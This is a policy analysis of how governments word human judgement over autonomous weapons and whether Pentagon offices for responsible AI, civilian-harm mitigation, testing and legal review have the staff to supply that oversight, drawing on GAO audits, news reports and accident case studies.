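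The review conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years developing rules. More than 100 states had wanted a binding treaty, but Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States also opposed binding rules, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian outlet that draws on The Guardian and AP. The conference did not settle whether the result would be binding. The agreement fell short of repeated appeals to start negotiating a treaty, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), although existing law already applies to these weapons.

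In an August paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed stricter rules that would depend less on the meaning of judgement. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A warehouse becomes a military target only if someone uses it for a military purpose, so under the proposal a person would have to decide whether to attack it.

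| Document | Date | Main wording | Who is accountable | Autonomy permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | 2012, revised 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | Full, after senior review or under an exemption |
| US targeting doctrine | April 2026 | AI initiates actions "with human monitoring" (future systems) | The commander | Possibly full in future |
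| US presidential memorandum | June 2026 | "respect the chain of command" | Commanders and agency heads, for civil liberties | Sets no limit |
| British policy | 2022 | "context-appropriate human involvement" | The chain of command | Attacks within limits that people set |
| NATO principles | 2021 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Humans, with no post named | Sets no limit |
| Chinese paper for the UN talks | 2022 | Weapons must stay under human control | Humans, with no post named | All but a narrow class of uncontrollable weapons |
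| Political Declaration | 2023 | "a responsible human chain of command and control" | The chain of command | Sets no limit beyond existing law |
| UN experts' draft | December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | States and individuals in the chain of command | Weapons whose effects people can anticipate and limit |

### Judgement before the strike

Almost every government in these talks endorses human judgement or control. This is poor evidence that automation makes judgement more valuable, because governments would have reason to use the same words even if human approval only reassured voters. The wording also leaves a great deal undecided, since Austria and Russia can both accept it.

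The procedures are better evidence of what officials believe than the phrases are. Under this directive, the Pentagon requires two senior reviews for most new autonomous weapons but none for semi-autonomous ones. It also requires continued monitoring, because a weapon that passed its tests may encounter conditions that the tests did not cover. Officials who wanted to field weapons quickly had little reason to add these requirements, so the reviews suggest that they thought autonomy increased the need for human judgement before a weapon is used. This is still an opinion about need, however well informed, and the exemptions show that it does not extend to every weapon.

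The rules move judgement from the strike to earlier stages. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in May that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, provided people are confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend", AP reported. People would then exercise most of their judgement beforehand, when deciding whether the evidence justified that confidence.

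Judging early can work well when the limits are tight. Suppose a weapon is wrong 3% of the time and its commander must examine the results after every 20 attacks, as the UN draft's limit on numbers would permit. On average, the weapon would make 0.6 mistakes before each check, or two if a bad update raised its error rate to 10%. Covering 200 attacks would take ten checks instead of 200 separate approvals, and the commander could do each check thoroughly.

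People who make judgements before a weapon is used have to foresee the situations in which it will operate. The criteria in Patriot's software were broad enough to fit a returning Tornado, which shows how hard this is. Directive 3000.09 requires somebody to watch for such mismatches between software and real conditions once a weapon is in service, but this helps only if that person can get the software changed or the weapon switched off.

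Accountability has not clearly moved along with judgement. The three officials who approve an autonomous weapon have the authority, information and time that the officer with 1,000 approvals in a day lacked, so they could fairly answer for the error rate they accepted. Yet the directive prescribes no consequences for a careless approval, and the Pentagon keeps the approvals secret. The April doctrine makes the commander responsible for the strike, even if the decisive choice was a setting that an engineer chose two years earlier. The UN draft comes closer to a solution by applying responsibility from a weapon's development to its use, but it does not specify who would answer for the design.

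Early judgement can also be rushed. On 28 September Hegseth ordered faster approval of weapons against drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish a review within ten days of getting the information they need, and approvers will give interim permission when tests suggest low or manageable risk. Commanders must weigh the dangers of both delay and use. Weighing delay is reasonable when drones are killing soldiers, and under the memo a system succeeds only if trained people can use it lawfully and safely. But an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, which makes refusing harder than approving.

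## Whether military institutions can supply judgement and oversight

A ten-day limit on legal reviews does no harm if there are enough lawyers to meet it. Most safeguards in military doctrine also depend on staff whose jobs are easy to cut, such as testers, record-keepers and those who map where civilians live. Audits and staffing figures are the best public evidence of whether an armed force employs these people. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, and most of the evidence since January 2025 shows staff numbers falling.

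### Three people in the responsible-AI office

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In May 2021 the deputy defence secretary set out six "tenets" for applying them, an approach the department calls Responsible AI. The tenets cover governance, soldiers' trust in the systems, how the department develops and buys AI, the checking of requirements, cooperation with allies and industry, and the workforce. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

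The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed progress on the plan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, explains that a central AI office writes the guidance while the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. By February 2026, the central office's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were unfinished.

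A council that shares methods across the department also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during those months they had problems that colleagues elsewhere could have helped with. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Air Force struggled to find out how others had built their oversight structures while it was building its own. It also reports that the Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where one would expect to find most targeting software.

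Officials said the division had been busy with guidance on generative AI and was unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a restructuring. In August 2025 the central office lost its direct line to the deputy secretary and moved under the research and engineering chief. Wider staff reductions may have contributed. Hegseth froze civilian hiring in February 2025, and the department lost about a tenth of its civilian workforce that year. The law requires an analysis before such cuts, but GAO found that the department had not consistently done one, according to Lyskawa's *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (2026) and Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

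The services have their own staff to check the software, so seven empty posts in a central office do not prove that nobody checks it. What the people building the systems told the auditors is stronger evidence.

### Ten projects out of several hundred

Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Special Operations Command, about one AI project each. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

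The six who had found risks are probably the least worrying, since careful teams look for risks. It would be more useful to know how hard the other four had looked. The three who did not know about monitoring are a clearer problem, because software that passes its tests can fail when the terrain or the enemy changes. The tenets are not binding, so an official whose project ignored them had not necessarily broken a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they are "a memo, right, at the end of the day" and not a formal department instruction.

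EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) also reports that every project in the survey had taken at least one step on governance, and that nine of the ten organisations had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance.

GAO warns against generalising from these projects. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had drawn its ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%, or roughly 25 to 247 of the 378 projects. The sample wasn't random, because GAO took one project from each organisation, so a service with a hundred projects counts the same as an agency with two. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when an official may reasonably not know who will monitor the finished system. The survey does show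 that the tenets had not reached every project four years after the memo.

Later audits may be harder to interpret because the Pentagon has changed what "Responsible AI" means. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the term involves using models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Such policies were the issue in the dispute with Anthropic, but they have little to do with whether anyone tests or monitors a model, so a project could now count as more responsible without any additional testing.

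Britain is the closest comparison. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes how the ministry is organising its own oversight, but a ministry's report on itself is weaker evidence than an outside auditor's count of vacancies. No review like the GAO's seems to be public for Israel, China or Russia. The United States may therefore look worse than armed forces that are no better staffed but publish less.

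### The civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon launched its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan in 2022, after years of heavy civilian deaths in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. The plan placed specialists in the regional commands to work out how people lived in a combat zone, and some of them served as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up in 2023, trained staff and collected data. By early 2025 the programme employed just under 200 people and cost about $80 million a year.

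Hegseth then asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the civilian protection programme's staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that nine chose the 65% cut, the mildest option, and the other two, in charge of nuclear weapons and cyber operations, asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and warned that losing them would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

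This is unusually good evidence that officers found the work useful, because they put it in writing a year before the war with Iran and contradicted a defence secretary whose views they knew. But officers tend to defend their own staff, and the Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it.

Hegseth cut civilian protection staff more deeply than any of the commanders had wanted. By the start of the war about two dozen people remained, some of them part-time. Central Command had said it needed at least nine specialists to function, but it was left with one. (Bloomberg put Central Command's original team at ten, not 16.) The Center of Excellence went from 40 people to nine during 2025. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the center also scrapped a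 database of civilian-harm records while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth regarded the programme as "woke" and a distraction from lethality. The Pentagon said publicly that it was reviewing the structure and moving the work into the combat commands, according to natoaktual.cz, a Czech site that summarises Politico. That would be sensible if the commands had gained people to do the work, but the command that was about to strike 13,000 targets was left with one. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that a defence official claimed Maven offers a "better layer of protection". Maven's new checks may help, but they came after Minab, and software that looks for civilian sites needs somebody to keep records of those sites.

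In a May 2026 evaluation, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had in effect been shutting down parts of a programme that Congress requires, possibly in breach of federal law, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that the department had asked Congress to repeal the requirement in May 2025. Just Security notes doubts about the political independence of the inspector general's office, whose previous head the administration had dismissed. Those doubts make its criticism more credible, if anything, though Wes Bryant, who used to run harm assessments at the Center, called the report a "whitewash". On the day the report came out, the commander of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) notes that the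 military could have done so with the database it had stopped funding.

The number of deaths caused by the cuts is unknown. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school at Minab, but even a full team of 16 might not have reached it, since each member would have had about 63 of the first day's 1,000 targets to review. Nobody seems to have compared strikes the specialists reviewed with those they didn't, and the Center had barely reached full strength when the cuts began. US strikes in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians by the Pentagon's count, but Hegseth was also loosening the rules of engagement in that period, so the deaths can't be attributed to the cuts alone.

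In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its old size. The commanders who had answered Hegseth's poll supported this plan, which amounts to the option most of them had picked a year earlier. In July the Center still had nine people.

### Testers and lawyers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which is separate from the armed services, judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The services run their own tests, but they also want the weapons, so Congress created the office in 1983 to have them checked by people without that interest. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He called the functions he was removing redundant and expected to save more than $300 million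 a year.

Legal advice is harder to measure. Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the armed services in February 2025, saying he wanted lawyers who would not act as roadblocks. In March 2026 he announced further cuts to the lawyers who advise commanders, according to the Greek news site Zougla. The firings alone prove little about the quality of advice, since a new chief lawyer's may be as good as the old one's. But a junior lawyer who has seen the firings may hesitate to tell a general that a strike is unlawful. The number of lawyers who review targets would settle the question of capacity, but it does not appear to be public.

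| Staff | Before | After | Reason the department gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Division | 10 authorised posts | 3 filled, February 2026 | Restructuring |
| Civilian-harm staff, all commands | Just under 200 | About two dozen, early 2026 | Moving the work into combat commands |
| Civilian-harm staff, Central Command | 16 | 1 | The same |
| Civilian Protection Center | 40, January 2025 | 9, end of 2025 | The same |
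| Independent test office | 94 | 46 ordered, May 2025 | Redundant functions |

Headcounts measure capacity but not skill, and 46 good testers could be better than 94 mediocre ones. Training may also make up for some of the loss, since the West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did. However, training cannot give officers information that nobody has recorded.

### Accidents that begin in procurement

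Losing testers matters more if accidents begin in the way an armed force buys its software. In *Machine Failing*, published in the *Texas National Security Review* in winter 2024/25, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that they do. Theories of accidents have mostly focused on the organisation that operates a system. One school holds that complicated, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail whatever anyone does, and its rival holds that disciplined crews can prevent nearly all failures. Ding examines how the software was developed before it reached those crews. The Pentagon has traditionally developed software in a fixed order, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor builds to them, and operators try the result near the end. By then it is expensive to change a confusing screen, so crews have to adapt to it.

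Ding compares three sets of accidents with an operation that went better, and traces the crews' mistakes to decisions made during development. The accidents include the shootdown by the cruiser *Vincennes* and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Before the systems entered service, operators could have objected to the cruiser's altitude displays and to Patriot's broad criteria for classifying targets as missiles.

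The third case is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The crew used touchscreens to control steering and speed, and they lost track of which station controlled what while moving some of the controls between stations. The Navy surveyed its sailors only after the collision, found that they wanted physical throttles, and decided to put them back.

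Ding gives the 2021 evacuation of Kabul as a contrasting case. An Air Force software unit had developed a flight-planning tool with the people who used it, and could repair it during the airlift.

The mechanism is convincing, but four cases chosen after the fact cannot show how much it matters. If nearly all US military software of the period got user feedback late, late feedback cannot explain why these crews had accidents and others with the same equipment did not. The evacuation also differed from a missile engagement in many ways besides its software. Ding adds a measure of institutional quality that an outsider can check in advance, namely how early users see a system and whether the developers have to listen to them.

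On that measure the Pentagon still does poorly. GAO reported in December 2025 that the Pentagon's testing policies for most major weapons did not reflect leading companies' practice of involving testers early and getting user feedback throughout, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The department agreed at least partly with 12 of GAO's 13 recommendations. It rejected one that asked the Navy to write continuing user input into its test plans, and the Navy replied that its policy already tells programmes to work with fleet operators. A separate GAO review found that Pentagon policies do not require staff to collect lessons from buying AI.

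Maven is a difficult case for Ding's recommendation. Engineers sat beside soldiers and updated the software every 90 days, which is close to what Ding recommends, yet some staff at Central Command still misunderstood what it checked. Users can complain about a confusing screen but are unlikely to report that a warning failed to appear. An independent tester who put outdated records into the system would be more likely to find such a fault.

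### Answering for delay

Two rules from 2026 hold people accountable for opposite things. One keeps developers fully accountable for the AI-generated code they use, including any mistakes in it. The other, Hegseth's September guidance on counter-drone weapons, holds officials accountable for delay, partly through the ten-day limit on legal reviews.

The rule for developers stops anyone from blaming the model, but it may hold them to a standard they can't meet. Suppose an AI agent writes 9,000 lines of code in an afternoon and a developer can carefully read 300 lines an hour. Reading it all would take 30 hours. If the code has to go out the next morning, the developer, much like the officer with 1,000 approvals, is accountable for work that nobody could have checked. The rule does more good if developers can miss the deadline without being punished.

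The ten-day limit raises a similar staffing problem. If 30 requests arrive in a month and each takes a lawyer five working days, a legal office needs about eight lawyers. With only four, each request would get less than three working days of a lawyer's time. The ten days start only when the lawyers have the information they need. This gives them some protection, but a lawyer who keeps asking for more information also causes delay.

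There is a serious case for hurrying. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles built to withstand roadside bombs. The vehicles did not arrive in large numbers until 2007, after Defence Secretary Robert Gates made them a priority, and roadside bombs killed many troops in the meantime. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the department had known about the threat and the vehicles for years before the war. Economists have since disputed how many more lives the vehicles saved than cheaper ones would have. More recently, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, which shows how dangerous weak defences can be, although no public evidence links those deaths to a slow review. Hegseth makes the same argument about AI in general, saying that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

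Whether Hegseth is right depends on the weapon. A counter-drone system might save one life a week but have a one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault that would kill 20 people. A review that always found the fault would save two lives on average. A ten-day delay would lose about 1.4 lives, so the review would be worth doing, but a two-month delay would lose nearly nine. If rushed reviewers found the fault only half the time, even the ten-day review would save just one life on average, fewer than the delay would lose. A deadline therefore helps when there are enough reviewers to do the work properly in that time. Cutting the number of reviewers as well makes the review less likely to be worth the delay, which gives the next official a reason to abolish it.

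The Pentagon gets around this trade-off by granting interim permission, which lets troops have the weapon before the remaining checks are finished. This is probably right for a base under attack, provided somebody watches how the weapon behaves and can withdraw it.
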